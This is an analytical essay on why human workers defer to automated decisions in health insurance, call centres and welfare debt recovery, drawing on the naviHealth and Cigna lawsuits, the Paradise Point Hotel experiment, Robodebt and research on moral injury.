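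Karl Sandin, a rehabilitation doctor in California who often argued with naviHealth's physicians over requests for his patients, said that they seldom had much information and that he often persuaded them to approve the care. Their readiness to change their minds makes it seem more likely that they had not looked at the details until someone outside the company told them than that they were simply obeying orders. UnitedHealth Group's court filing reports about 122 medical directors and some 2,000 care coordinators, or roughly one doctor to sixteen coordinators.

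The allegations against Cigna, another large US insurer, go further. According to the industry newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, the plaintiffs in a California lawsuit say that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. That is too fast to open a patient's file. If the allegation is correct, the doctors deferred to the system without seeing the cases or forming their own opinions, and their signatures gave patients no more protection than a clerk's would have.

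Cigna is contesting the lawsuit, and the court has not ruled on whether Cigna's doctors worked this way. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October members of Cigna plans asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. The court's April *Minute Order* (2026) had set deadlines of 15 October for that request and 23 December for Cigna's opposition. The second deadline may also have moved.

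### A simple model of overriding

The pressures at naviHealth can be put into a small model. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a worker believes that the system is wrong about a case with probability *q*. Three costs fall on her personally:

- *m* is the cost of passing on a wrong decision, such as guilt or an angry phone call.
- *c* is the cost of overriding, whether or not she is right. It includes the effort and any ground she loses on her targets.
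- *d* is the penalty if she overrides and turns out to be mistaken.

If she follows the system, her expected cost is *q* × *m*. If she overrides it, she pays *c* for certain and *d* whenever the system was right after all, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. She overrides when

*q* × *m* > *c* + (1 − *q*) × *d*.

Solving for *q* gives *q* > (*c* + *d*) / (*m* + *d*). The right-hand side is the threshold, or how certain she must be for acting to be worthwhile to her.

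| *m* | *c* | *d* | Certainty needed to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 73% |
| 10 | 6 | 20 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 20 | no certainty is enough |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 50% |
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 60% |

In the first row, a mistaken override counts against the worker twice as much as a wrong refusal, so she sends out refusals that she thinks are 70% likely to be wrong. In the claims example, a wrongful refusal and a mistaken payment counted equally, so overriding reduced errors whenever the worker was more than 50% likely to be right. When she thinks a refusal is between 50% and 73% likely to be wrong, she can see that overriding it would probably correct a mistake, but she still has a personal reason not to.

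In the second row, overriding the system takes more work, as it would if managers added a form or tightened a target, and she now needs to be 87% certain that the system is wrong before she overrides it. In the third, passing on a wrong refusal also bothers her less, and she follows the system even when she knows it is wrong. This happens whenever *c* is at least as large as *m*, because even a worker who is certain has to bear *c* to avoid *m*.

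The last two rows show the effect of possible remedies. Reducing the penalty from 20 to 6 lowers the threshold to 50% when *c* is low, but when *c* is 6, the threshold is still 60% even with no penalty. On these numbers, if an employer promised not to punish honest mistakes but kept the forms and the targets, its staff would still let through refusals they thought were probably wrong.

The patient's loss enters the formula only through *m*, so even a family's loss of its savings counts only as much as the worker feels it. A case manager who talks to the family every week probably has a higher *m* than a physician who sees the file once. A company that gives the physician the final decision may therefore be giving it to the person least troubled by a mistake.

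A limit on total days makes *c* vary from one patient to the next. A case manager with four spare days can extend one stay by three days without missing her target. If she gets the same request a week later, when she has no days left, granting it means a conversation with her supervisor. Two patients in the same condition could then get different answers because of how quickly other patients had recovered.

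People do not work out fractions before they act, and workers differ in ways the model ignores. Some nurses will fight for a patient whatever the consequences, and the current naviHealth employee who refused to fill in the spreadsheet took a risk that a worker following the model would have avoided. The model also assumes that the worker has looked at the case closely enough to have an opinion, which time pressure often prevents.

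### Scripts, blocked refunds and call scoring

The same three variables apply in call centres, usually with smaller sums at stake. A script raises *d*, because an agent may lose marks for a wrong answer of her own but is not blamed for one she reads from the script. When the system blocks a refund, she cannot override it herself, so *c* becomes the time it takes to find a supervisor and argue for lifting the block.

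That time counts against her, since call centres commonly measure agents by average handling time, the mean length of a call including the notes that follow it. Suppose an agent takes 70 calls a day against a target of six minutes. A customer has a good case for a refund that the software has blocked, and the call takes 20 minutes because she needs a supervisor's consent. She is now 14 minutes over, and to meet the target she must take about 12 seconds off each of the other 69 calls. With two such customers in a day, she must take about 25 seconds off each of the rest. She can still seek the exception, but either her score suffers or her next callers get less time, much as the other patients had to make up for one patient's extra week under the 1% margin. She can avoid this by telling the customer that the system won't allow a refund, which takes ten seconds and is true of her own screen.

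An agent who earns bonuses for speed, as those at the software company in the chat study did, loses some pay when she spends 20 minutes on a customer's refund.

Automated call scoring makes the company more likely to notice when an agent departs from the script. A supervisor who checks calls by listening to them has time for only a few per agent. Scoring software transcribes the calls and compares each with a checklist of items such as reading a required warning. If an agent takes 1,400 calls a month and the supervisor listens to five, the chance that the supervisor hears any particular departure is about one in 280. If software scores every call, the departure is almost certain to be recorded, so the expected penalty rises about 280-fold even if the punishment stays the same.

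The effect on deference depends on what the checklist penalizes. An agent who loses marks only for leaving out a legal warning can still argue for her customer. If she loses marks for offering an exception, or for a long silence while she reads the account history, she will probably offer fewer exceptions and spend less time reading. A company could also use the recordings to look for customers whom agents had wrongly turned away, which would make it riskier for agents to follow the system in error. In the model, this would increase *m*, whereas ordinary scoring increases *c* and *d*.

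### More cases than anyone can check

Workers can defer to the system without any target or penalty if they have too many cases. A reviewer with 200 cases and an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. Suppose she needs five minutes to read a file properly and half a minute to approve one unread. If she has to clear all 200, she can read 84 and must approve the other 116 unread. Whether she trusts the system doesn't affect those 116 approvals, because she never forms an opinion of the cases.

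NaviHealth's case managers had more time than this, but also much more to do for each patient. The case manager with 27 patients said that her list had grown to 40 during one recent week. In a 40-hour week, that would cut her average time per patient from about 89 minutes to 60, and in that time she had to collect records, attend meetings and speak to the patient or the family. She told STAT that it was impossible to do all of it correctly.

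*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) makes a general argument about this problem. It discusses programmers who approve code produced by AI agents, but claims that its argument holds wherever automated systems generate large numbers of decisions and a person has to approve each one. It distinguishes authority, the formal right to make a decision, from capacity, which means having the time, attention and access to evidence needed to understand it. A "responsibility vacuum" exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority and capacity for it.

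Romanchuk and Bondar compare the number of decisions that need approval each day (*G*) with the number that one person can properly check in a day (*H*). While *G* is no greater than *H*, the person who approves a decision can also understand it. As *G* grows, reviewers have less time for each decision, until they have too little to work out what it does and how it could go wrong. They then keep approving decisions but rely on substitutes for the evidence, such as a green mark showing that automatic tests have passed. Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review. They do not attribute it to automation bias, because even a perfectly alert and well-trained reviewer would have to do the same.

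They also argue that adding automatic checks makes the problem worse. Each check gives the reviewer another quick signal to look at but no more time, so the underlying material gets less attention. In the kitchen-floor case, the examiner's signals agreed only because they all followed from the same wrong cause code, and another signal derived from that code would have reassured him further. The plumber's invoice would have given him new information, but it took longer to open.

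Romanchuk and Bondar offer no measurements, and two of their assumptions fit insurance less well than software. They treat the volume of decisions as practically unlimited because AI agents can produce code in parallel. The number of insurance claims depends mainly on how many customers fall ill or have accidents. An insurer can create more decisions by reviewing the same patient repeatedly, but it can usually estimate the total and hire enough people to read the files. If it hires too few, the vacuum results from a budget that somebody approved.

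They also describe checking as abruptly ceasing to work as a basis for decisions once volume passes a threshold, but it declines gradually if the reviewer can choose the cases that most need checking. The reviewer with 200 cases could still read 84 properly. If she chose the ones with the largest sums, or those in which a document contradicts the system, she might catch a good share of the serious errors. Whether she can do so depends on the order in which the software presents the cases and on whether it shows her the contradictions. A fixed limit per file then does more damage than the total suggests, because it prevents her from spending ten minutes on a difficult case.

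Their definition does describe something that can happen at much lower volumes. At naviHealth, the care coordinator knew the patient but could not refuse care, and the supervisor admitted that the physician, who could, did not always read what the coordinator had written. When a physician refused care without reading it, one person made the decision and another understood the case, even if neither was overworked.

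Romanchuk and Bondar identify three solutions. An organisation can limit the number of decisions to what its people can check, make somebody responsible for whole batches and their results, or openly let the system decide and take responsibility as an organisation. They reject better training as a solution, and the reviewer's workload partly supports this view. A course on automation bias might help her pick the right 84 files, but she would still have no time to read the other 116.

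## Whether workers feel less responsible when a system decides

Workers who defer to a system because of targets or lack of time may or may not feel less responsible for the result. What they say at work is poor evidence either way, because an agent can tell a customer "The system won't let me" because it is convenient and still blame herself later.

*How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports growing evidence that AI makes its users feel less responsible for the consequences of decisions. Experiments can test this more directly than interviews because researchers can change one feature of the work and keep the rest the same. *It's not my responsibility* (Jolly, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025), the experiment closest to the jobs discussed here, concerns hotel customer service. It examined whether people who have little say in how they use an algorithm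 treat customers worse, and whether they then hold someone else responsible.

### Twelve emails to a hotel

Participants played customer service officers at the fictional Paradise Point Hotel and answered 12 emails from guests. For each email they chose between two replies, which supposedly came from an AI system called SmartAnswer. The researchers had written both replies.

The hotel set its officers targets for the bookings they secured and the revenue they could reasonably take credit for. Eight of the emails were routine, such as a guest asking to leave luggage before check-in. In the other four, one reply was fair to the guest and the other cheated the guest in a way that helped the officer meet the targets.

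In one of these dilemmas, a guest called Maria Parsons had used loyalty points that should have reduced her bill to $160, but the hotel had charged her $300. One reply was to apologise and promise that the accounts department would refund the $140. The other was to tell her that $300 was the total and that the hotel could not refund her, even if her points had disappeared.

Before the experiments, 21 online raters judged how unethical each reply was, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), and how it would affect the officer's targets, from 1 (harm them) to 3 (help them). The table gives their average ratings for the four dilemmas.

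| Guest's complaint | Fair reply: unethical | Unfair reply: unethical | Fair reply: targets | Unfair reply: targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty points not applied | 1.00 | 2.95 | 1.24 | 2.81 |
| Wrong room | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.86 | 2.57 |
| Surprise booking fee | 1.00 | 2.57 | 1.38 | 2.76 |
| Surprise check-out fee | 1.00 | 2.33 | 1.19 | 2.76 |

The raters saw nothing wrong with any of the fair replies, so participants probably understood which reply was the decent one. The raters thought the unfair replies were moderately bad. The reply about the check-out fee scored below the researchers' minimum of 2.5, but they kept it because it so clearly helped the targets. The raters also found the emails realistic, giving each dilemma at least 4.67 out of 5.

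### Granting and removing discretion

The two groups of participants differed only in the email they received from the guest services manager, Riley Watson. In both versions, Watson announced that the hotel had invested in AI and reminded officers that their ratings depended on bookings and revenue. Watson then gave officers wide freedom to decide how to answer guests in one version and very little in the other. The versions were 140 and 141 words long, so that neither took more effort to read.

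To check that readers noticed the difference, the researchers had thirteen people rate the job described in each email on a five-point scale. Ratings of freedom to make decisions averaged 4.23 for the generous version and 2.00 for the restrictive one. Ratings of the job's variety, importance and feedback did not differ significantly between the versions.

Participants in the restricted group could still choose the fair reply, which appeared beside the unfair one and took no more clicks. In this respect, the hotel task differs from the work of insurance adjusters. If the restricted group behaved worse, extra effort could not be the reason.

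Nobody in the experiment had to override SmartAnswer, because it had supposedly offered both replies. Participants followed the system whether or not they refunded Maria Parsons. Jolly and colleagues therefore tested how people choose when they believe the choice is hardly theirs, not whether people accept a machine's answer that they would otherwise reject.

### How the two groups behaved

For the first study, the researchers recruited 289 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They excluded 13, mostly for failing attention checks or finishing implausibly fast, which left 276. Participants in the restricted group chose unfair replies more often than those with more freedom.

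The researchers registered this prediction in August 2019, before collecting the main data, so they did not choose it to fit the results. They designed the study to detect a difference of about 50%, such as an average of one unfair reply per person in one group and one and a half in the other, out of a possible four. They calculated that they needed 210 people for a 90% chance of finding a difference that large. The sample was big enough for that, but it might have missed a much smaller effect.

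The researchers also asked why the email changed behaviour. Participants rated how responsible they felt for the consequences of their decisions and how meaningful they found the work, since either could suffer when people lose control over a job. Meaning did not explain the difference between the groups. For responsibility, the researchers had hoped to use the random allocation of the two emails to estimate how much a change in felt responsibility altered the replies. That method is valid only if the email affects the replies in no other way, and they concluded that their design did not meet its assumptions. They instead used ordinary mediation analysis, which tests whether the people who felt less responsible were also the ones who behaved worse.

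That analysis is weaker. Random allocation shows that the email caused the difference in replies, but the researchers did not randomly assign how responsible participants felt. People who feel little responsibility may differ in other ways that also make them readier to cheat a guest. The researchers adjusted for one such trait, honesty-humility, a personality measure covering sincerity and fairness, but could not adjust for every such difference.

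The restrictive email might also have influenced officers in other ways. An officer who has little say and whose rating depends on revenue may conclude that the hotel wants the reply that brings in more money, and he might expect trouble if he picks the other one. In the model of overriding described earlier, this would increase *d*, the penalty for a mistaken override, and it would change his behaviour even if he felt fully responsible for it. The restrictive email in the first study encouraged such thoughts by telling officers that following SmartAnswer's options was in their "best interests".

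### Whom participants held responsible

The second study addressed part of this problem. The researchers removed the phrase about best interests and presented SmartAnswer as a way to help officers meet their targets more efficiently. They also gave officers in both groups a plausible reason to be there by asking them to watch for suggested replies that did not fit a guest's question. They recruited 268 people and kept 256.

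The study used a new measure of responsibility. Participants rated how far each of several parties should be held responsible for any negative consequences of their work, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The parties included the participants themselves, three authorities connected with the task, and a customer. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, so a participant could hold both himself and the manager completely responsible.

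Participants gave these ratings twice, once after a quarter of the task, when they had answered only routine emails, and again at the end. People who have just cheated someone have a motive to say that it was not their fault. A low early rating of one's own responsibility cannot be an excuse for an unfair reply, because it came before the first dilemma. The researchers planned to use the early rating for personal responsibility and the late one, which could include some excuses, for displacement.

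Jolly and colleagues found that people in the restricted group felt less personally responsible for the negative consequences of their decisions and attributed that responsibility to an authority, which could be a person or the technology itself. This is the most direct support available for the second claim in the common view. It also suggests that people can shift responsibility to software as they do to the human authorities Bandura described, at least when responsibility is measured on a rating scale.

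The researchers planned to count unfair replies in Study 2 as well, but in their abstract they report the difference in conduct for Study 1 and the difference in responsibility for Study 2. The claim that restricted workers treat customers worse therefore rests on Study 1, in which the email contained the questionable phrase.

A smaller complication is that the researchers changed how they calculated displacement after registering their plan, which they disclose. Another is that the new emails differed in more than discretion. The 17 colleagues of the first author who rated them thought the restricted job also gave officers less feedback on their performance (2.71 against 3.35 out of 5). The gap in decision-making freedom was about four times as wide, so feedback is unlikely to account for the result.

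A more serious problem is that the scale may not have measured felt responsibility. Participants said who *should be held* responsible, which is closer to a judgement about blame. A nurse who thinks her employer should answer for a premature discharge may still feel that she did it. Similarly, a participant who gave the manager a 5 and himself a 2 may have been expressing an opinion about fairness in organisations, and may have felt as responsible as anyone else.

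### What the hotel study can say about AI

Both groups in the hotel study believed they were using AI, and they differed in how much freedom a human manager gave them, so the study is not good evidence that AI makes workers feel less responsible. No group worked from a printed manual or took suggested replies from a supervisor, so we cannot tell how much SmartAnswer's supposed intelligence contributed. The same restrictive email about a binder of approved replies might have had the same effect.

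This may be the more useful finding for employers, because insurers and call centres can rarely avoid using software but do decide how much discretion to leave their workers. The support agents at Alibaba could ignore every suggestion, much like the participants with more freedom. NaviHealth's case managers, by their own account, were closer to the restricted group, and they also had targets.

If a tight limit on discretion does reduce felt responsibility, it adds to the other pressures on workers. In the model of overriding, *m* is a worker's reluctance to pass on a wrong decision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that restricting her discretion halves *m* from 10 to 5, while *c*, the burden of an override, stays at 2 and *d* stays at 20. The certainty she needs before overriding rises from 73% to 88%. An employer who adds a form to every override and tells staff to stick to the system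 would both raise *c* and lower *m*, but might notice only the rise in *c*.

The hotel results may not apply directly to insurance workers. Participants in the first study received a flat $6 for about half an hour's work, whichever replies they chose. The hotel and the guest, Maria Parsons, were fictional, so participants could not lose a job or harm a real customer. They may therefore have chosen unfair replies more readily than they would at work. But they may also have felt less of the pressure that leads real employees to treat customers unfairly. These two effects would bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

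Half an hour is also too short for habits to form. An adjuster who has sent refusals for six years may have stopped thinking about responsibility, or may have thought about it more than she would like. The researchers ran the first study in 2019 and registered the second in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, so participants had little idea of what an AI that drafts replies could do. People who now use one every day might hold it more responsible than the participants did, or less.

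### Evidence that less discretion can improve conduct

Earlier studies of job autonomy in general contradict the idea that taking away discretion makes people behave worse. In surveys of Israeli employees, those who experienced more autonomy were more satisfied with their jobs but also behaved unethically more often. In experiments, American employees read policies from real corporations, and those who read generous autonomy policies were more likely to behave unethically than those who read restrictive ones or policies unrelated to autonomy.

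The conflict may depend on who is harmed. In the hotel study, the unfair reply harmed a customer and benefited the employer. Many other kinds of misconduct, such as padding expenses or claiming hours not worked, harm the employer, and discretion gives workers more opportunity for them. A tight system could therefore reduce misconduct against the employer while encouraging misconduct against customers. That would suit an employer that tracks its own losses from staff misconduct but not its customers' losses. No study has compared the two kinds of misconduct under the same system, so this is a guess.

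Lee, Cheong and Ahn, in *A curvilinear relationship between task autonomy and employee moral disengagement*, matched data from 225 employees and their supervisors at various organisations in South Korea. Moral disengagement was highest among employees with a moderate amount of autonomy and lower among those with very little or a great deal.

If that curve applied to insurers, removing an adjuster's last bit of discretion would make her less inclined to excuse herself, which is the opposite of what Jolly and colleagues found. But the Korean study compared people in different jobs, who differ in more than autonomy. For instance, a company may give little discretion to staff it already distrusts. The hotel experiment avoids that problem by allocating people at random, though the Korean study has the advantage of examining employees in real jobs. Together, the two studies do not support a general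 rule that less discretion means less responsibility. One good experiment supports the narrower claim that people with little say over an algorithm hold themselves less responsible when it leads them to harm a customer.

### People who are there to correct the machine

Regulators and companies often offer a "human in the loop", a person who checks a machine's decision before it takes effect, as protection against bad automated decisions. *Algorithms as partners in crime* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) used online experiments to test whether people are good at correcting immoral decisions. In one arrangement, a person decided and either a machine or another person checked the decision. In the other, the machine decided and a person could correct it.

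Krügel and colleagues found that people behaved much the same whether a machine or a human checked their decisions. When people had to correct a machine, they took advantage of its bad decisions instead of fixing them, and the researchers call such people "partners in crime".

Exploiting a system's bad decision differs from automation bias because the worker has an interest in leaving the decision alone. Training him to spot errors would only help him find more to exploit. An examiner who passes a wrongful refusal because he did not open the invoice needs more time or a better screen. But if he knows the refusal is wrong and lets it stand because refusals help his figures, his employer needs to change how it measures his performance.

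Krügel and colleagues' result fits the idea that a machine's involvement makes people feel less responsible. Someone who would hesitate to make an unethical choice may find it easier to leave one in place when a machine made it. But the result also fits self-interest, since people may take advantage of a bad decision someone else has already made whether or not they feel less responsible for it. The findings cover only what people did, so they cannot establish which explanation applies.

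They conclude that the person should make the decision and the machine should check it. Many insurers do the reverse and have software recommend a decision before a person reviews the claim. If the person had decided first in the kitchen-floor case, the adjuster would have read the plumber's invoice and made her decision, and the software would then have flagged it if it looked out of line. She could not have told herself that the claim had already been refused when she opened the file.

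The arrangement protects customers only if the software flags the right decisions. If it flags above-average payments but not refusals, it will push adjusters only toward paying less, automating the one-sided questioning that former naviHealth employees described. Having the adjuster decide first also means she loses whatever she could have learned from the system before forming a view, which in the invented claims example was a good deal.

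### Acting on someone else's orders

Neither of these studies examined the experience of causing harm, and online tasks can hardly do so. Emilie Caspar and colleagues tried to in the laboratory, in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016). Participants sat in pairs and took turns being able to press a key that took a small sum of money from the other or, in some versions, gave the other a mildly painful electric shock. Pressing the key also earned them a little money. In some rounds the participant chose freely, and in others an experimenter stood by and ordered the harm.

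Caspar and colleagues measured the sense of agency, the feeling that one's own action caused an event. When people choose to press a key and a tone follows, they tend to judge the gap between the two as shorter than it was. Psychologists take this compression as a sign that the person experiences the tone as the result of the action. The researchers played a tone after each key press and asked participants to estimate the delay. Participants gave longer estimates when they acted under orders, closer to what people report when they move passively. Their brains' electrical response to the tone was also weaker.

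Participants did not have to discuss responsibility to produce this measure, so they could not easily bend it into an excuse, which is an advantage over the hotel study's questionnaire. The harm was also real, though small. But the illusion may not measure agency. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki, Lush and colleagues, 2019) found a similar compression when people merely watched one event cause another, which suggests that the illusion may reflect a belief about cause and effect and need not involve the feeling of having acted.

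Even if the measure is sound, it applies only loosely to office work. An order from someone standing nearby is hard to ignore, whereas an adjuster gets a recommendation on a screen from no particular person, and the consequence reaches a stranger days later. Because the result never follows her act within half a second, the timing illusion can't arise. A weaker sense of agency is also different from feeling less responsible. A driver whose foot slips may feel that the car moved by itself and still regard the accident as his doing.

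*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* describes experiments in which people instruct a machine to act for them. Their position is more like that of the managers who choose the software than that of the staff who receive its output.

### Many small shares

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) found diffusion of responsibility among people whose decisions train an algorithm. They varied how much each participant's choices counted in the training. When each person's choices counted for less, participants gave less weight to other people's interests, and the algorithms trained on those choices came to favour selfish decisions. Klockmann and colleagues report that changes in incentives cannot explain this.

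Customer service agents often help shape the systems they use, usually without thinking about it. At the software company, the supplier trained the assistant on past chats, so each agent's replies influenced what colleagues later saw. An agent who brushes off a customer in one chat out of several hundred thousand has almost no effect on what the model learns. But if most agents brush customers off because a single chat hardly matters, the model learns to do the same, and each agent can truthfully say that her own chats made almost no difference.

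This effect concerns what the system will do in future, whereas the adjuster in the kitchen-floor case had a large share in a single refusal. If a company split her task into four steps and gave each to a different employee, everyone's share would shrink, which might produce the same effect Klockmann and colleagues found, without any software.

### When feeling less responsible is accurate

According to the theory of moral disengagement, people displace responsibility to evade their own standards. This explanation assumes that they were responsible to begin with, which is not true of some workers. A call-centre agent whose refund button is disabled does not decide to refuse the refund, and if she feels little responsibility for the refusal, she is right. She is still responsible for what she can do, such as telling the customer how to complain.

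The hotel participants, by contrast, could always send the fair reply, so those who sent the unfair one could have avoided doing so. Yet they were right to hold the manager partly responsible, since Riley Watson had tied their ratings to revenue and told them they had little say. A high responsibility rating for the manager can reflect an accurate view of the organisation, an excuse, or some of each, and the number on the scale is the same in every case.

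To tell self-excuse from an accurate sense of responsibility, researchers could give neutral judges the same emails and instructions, ask how responsible an officer in that job would be, and compare the answers with the officers' ratings of themselves. If the officers rate themselves lower, the gap is a reasonable measure of self-excuse. If the ratings match, the restricted officers have noticed that the hotel took some of the decision away from them, and a course on personal accountability would teach them to feel responsible for something their employer controls.

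## Whether following the system spares workers moral injury

If a worker feels less responsible when a system decides, it seems she would also suffer less when the decision is wrong, because guilt depends on seeing the harm as one's own doing. The adjuster in the kitchen-floor case could tell herself that the software had already refused the claim and send the letter without feeling guilty.

Research on moral distress suggests that following the system can cause moral injury rather than prevent it. The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term in the 1980s for nurses who knew the right thing to do but worked in institutions that stopped them from doing it. If being stopped causes the distress, a system that takes decisions away from workers will make them feel worse whenever they can still see that a decision is wrong.

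### Guilt and betrayal

Both predictions could be correct, because they concern different feelings. Workers feel guilty about something they did themselves, and betrayed when an authority they trusted, such as an employer, behaves badly. An insurer that removes an adjuster's discretion gives her less reason to feel guilty, but it may also give her a reason to feel betrayed, since it hired her for her judgement and now has her pass on decisions she thinks are wrong.

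Suppose she rates her guilt over wrong refusals and her sense of betrayal from 0 to 10 (the numbers here are invented). While she can still pay a disputed claim herself, her guilt is 6 and her sense of betrayal is 2. After the insurer blocks her from paying, guilt falls to 3 and betrayal rises to 6. A questionnaire that covered only guilt would make it seem that the software had halved her distress.

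The difference also affects what she does. In the model of overriding, *m* is the personal burden of passing on a wrong decision. Guilt over a refusal belongs in *m*, because she can avoid it by paying the claim. Most of her anger at the insurer does not, because she will feel it whatever she does with this claim. So a worker can resent the system deeply and still follow it every time.

Some workers who defer feel neither guilt nor betrayal because they never notice the error. The examiner who approved the kitchen-floor refusal without opening the invoice feels no guilt because he does not know about the error, but he could feel guilty if he found out.

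### From combat to the office

Two definitions of moral injury dominate the research, and they have different implications for this question. Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans, defined it as a betrayal of what is right by someone with legitimate authority in a high-stakes situation, so a soldier could suffer it without having done anything wrong. In 2009, Brett Litz and colleagues widened the definition to include a person's own acts and failures, as well as wrongs they witness or learn about. *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession* (Skeadas, Louie and Roberts, 2026) connects this change to research on veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan, which paid more attention to soldiers' own decisions and perceived failures.

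Moving a decision from the worker to her superiors does not protect her from moral injury as Shay defines it, and under Litz's definition it spares her at most the harm of having committed the act.

Writers on military technology have considered the same question, since machines can distance soldiers from the people they harm. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a chapter on civilian harm, argues that teaming humans with AI will change the risk of moral injury. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on people who direct swarms of machines in emergencies, warns against assuming that remote operation prevents moral injury, because seeing victims through a screen can add to the moral burden. It also holds that the injury does not depend on whether the operator judged well or broke any rule. Neither work measures how operators feel.

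Skeadas and colleagues apply the concept of moral injury to technology company staff who deal with harmful content, again without data of their own. They suggest that distress often arises when an employer praises someone for work that conflicts with that person's values. An adjuster who earns a bonus for refusing claims she thinks may be valid would be in that position.

Researchers disagree about whether small, frequent wrongs can cause moral injury. Litz and a co-author reserve the term for rarer events that gravely threaten a person's integrity, and regard continuing pressures as a cause of moral distress. Others think repeated distress can build up into injury. Most wrongs in insurance and customer service are small and frequent. Ending payment for a nursing-home stay too early may count as high stakes, but refusing to waive a $30 fee hardly does, even if an agent refuses 40 times a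 week.

### Sixteen people with moral injuries from business

Nielsen, Agate and colleagues (2024), in *It's Business*, interviewed 16 people who said they had suffered moral injury while working for profit-making companies. They worked in fields such as architecture, banking, human resources, employment law, marketing and private education. The researchers do not list insurance claims or call centres among these fields, and they did not set out to study automated decisions.

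The interviews took place over Zoom and lasted 43 minutes on average. The experiences lasted a median of three years and an average of 4.3, which was raised by one person's 20 years. Most involved managers asking participants to act against their values. Managers told human resources staff to ignore complaints of bullying. A woman who worked in private education had to meet recruitment targets by persuading families to sign up for fees she knew they couldn't afford.

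Following a system can spare workers moral injury when its answer agrees with their moral judgement. One human resources specialist thought that hiring should follow standardised tests, but managers asked for changes to an applicant's pass mark so that they could reject the person. The specialist was troubled by having to act against a moral judgement, which following the test results would have avoided. An insurance adjuster might feel the same if a manager told her to refuse a claim that the software had correctly approved.

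The interviews partly support the idea that distance brings relief. An employment lawyer separated her private self, who had beliefs, from the lawyer clients paid to get the job done, and said this took the pressure off "in some ways". But she also described the work as a constant low-level challenge to her morality that made her doubt her beliefs about herself.

Having little power did not reliably prevent guilt either. The architect described feeling disempowered, but said that guilt about the decisions affected him most. Another participant had made a formal complaint. An outside investigator largely upheld it, but this had no result, and she was still ashamed of what she had been unable to do. Participants also reported anger, a sense of betrayal, insomnia, depression and burnout.

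Some workers resisted secretly. The woman in private education advised parents to cancel their direct debits, because the company could not restart a payment without a signed form. She also entered incorrect discounts so that missed targets would not attract head office's attention. She could have lost her job for this. In effect, she was overriding the company's rules without leaving a record, so an employer who counted only official overrides would have missed it.

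Fourteen of the 16 interviewees had left their employers by the time of the interview, and the other two were looking for work elsewhere. Some delayed leaving for financial reasons. One man stayed because he had just bought a home and would have lost it. Several later retrained or started their own businesses, partly to avoid being in the same position again.

These interviews cannot show how common moral injury is. Nielsen and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and social media. Their advertisement explained the concept, and they admitted only people who said they had experienced it. Workers who had passed on bad decisions for years without much discomfort had no reason to reply, so the study could not have found people protected by their distance from those decisions.

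These findings also complicate the distinction between guilt and betrayal. Participants cared more about which value someone had violated, such as fairness or care for others, than about who had violated it. A worker may not separate her distress about herself from her distress about her employer, even if researchers measure them separately in a questionnaire.

### Moral stress among service workers

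Larger surveys cover jobs closer to insurance and customer service, though they give less detail. Nielsen and colleagues summarise a 2012 study by DeTienne and colleagues, who found that service workers with more moral stress were less satisfied with their jobs, more tired and more inclined to leave. Younger workers reported more moral stress. Other researchers have linked moral distress or ethical tension to burnout among internal auditors, and to stress and work-family conflict across a range of business occupations.

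These findings make it unlikely that only soldiers and nurses suffer in this way. The direction of cause is unclear, since exhausted people may also find their work more morally troubling. The findings also don't cover automation. A service worker might feel moral stress because she has to follow a script and refuse a refund, or because she has to decide on refunds herself, and software would affect her differently in each case.

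### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's unlawful Robodebt scheme recovered supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It is a harder test of the relief hypothesis because employees had to deal with people harmed by an automated calculation that the employees had not designed and that senior officials defended.

The law based benefits on income in each fortnight, but the scheme took a person's annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging turns the $13,000 into $500 for every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $500 a fortnight while on benefits. People wrote this calculation into the process, and no learned model was involved.

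The responsible department had evidence of the problem before the Robodebt scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount. The summary does not give the size of the differences.

Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions until 2017 at Centrelink, the agency that pays the benefits, told the Royal Commission that the debts seemed "bizarre or magical". Bannister's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* reports that the debt team stopped giving him explanations, and that employees who raised concerns were told "over and over" that the system was working as intended. One worker warned the department in 2017 that staff "should not be the ones stealing from our customers".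 The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service* later praised this remark, after the government responsible for the scheme had been replaced.

*More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) quotes five anonymous submissions to the Commission about how this affected some employees. One employee said that managers had told staff to "shut up and just do our job". Another had been able to shrug off callers' abuse when confident of having treated people properly, but could not once the callers' anger was justified. This person knew that the decision came from far above, but still felt like "the one actively hurting people" and resigned.

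The relief hypothesis cannot easily explain that account, because the writer held senior people responsible for the scheme and was still distressed. The writer may have felt responsible for carrying out the policy, even though others were responsible for creating it. Or the distress may have been a reaction to callers' suffering, which would have been upsetting whoever had caused it.

In a third employee's account, deference followed distress, the reverse of the order the hypothesis assumes. This worker spoke to people in debt every day, burned out, and then "stopped questioning decisions that I knew were wrong". Deferring did not end the distress. The worker also described drinking at lunch, calling in sick and feeling so ashamed that they accepted callers' abuse as deserved. An auditor looking at this person's files would have seen someone who accepted the system's answers without objection.

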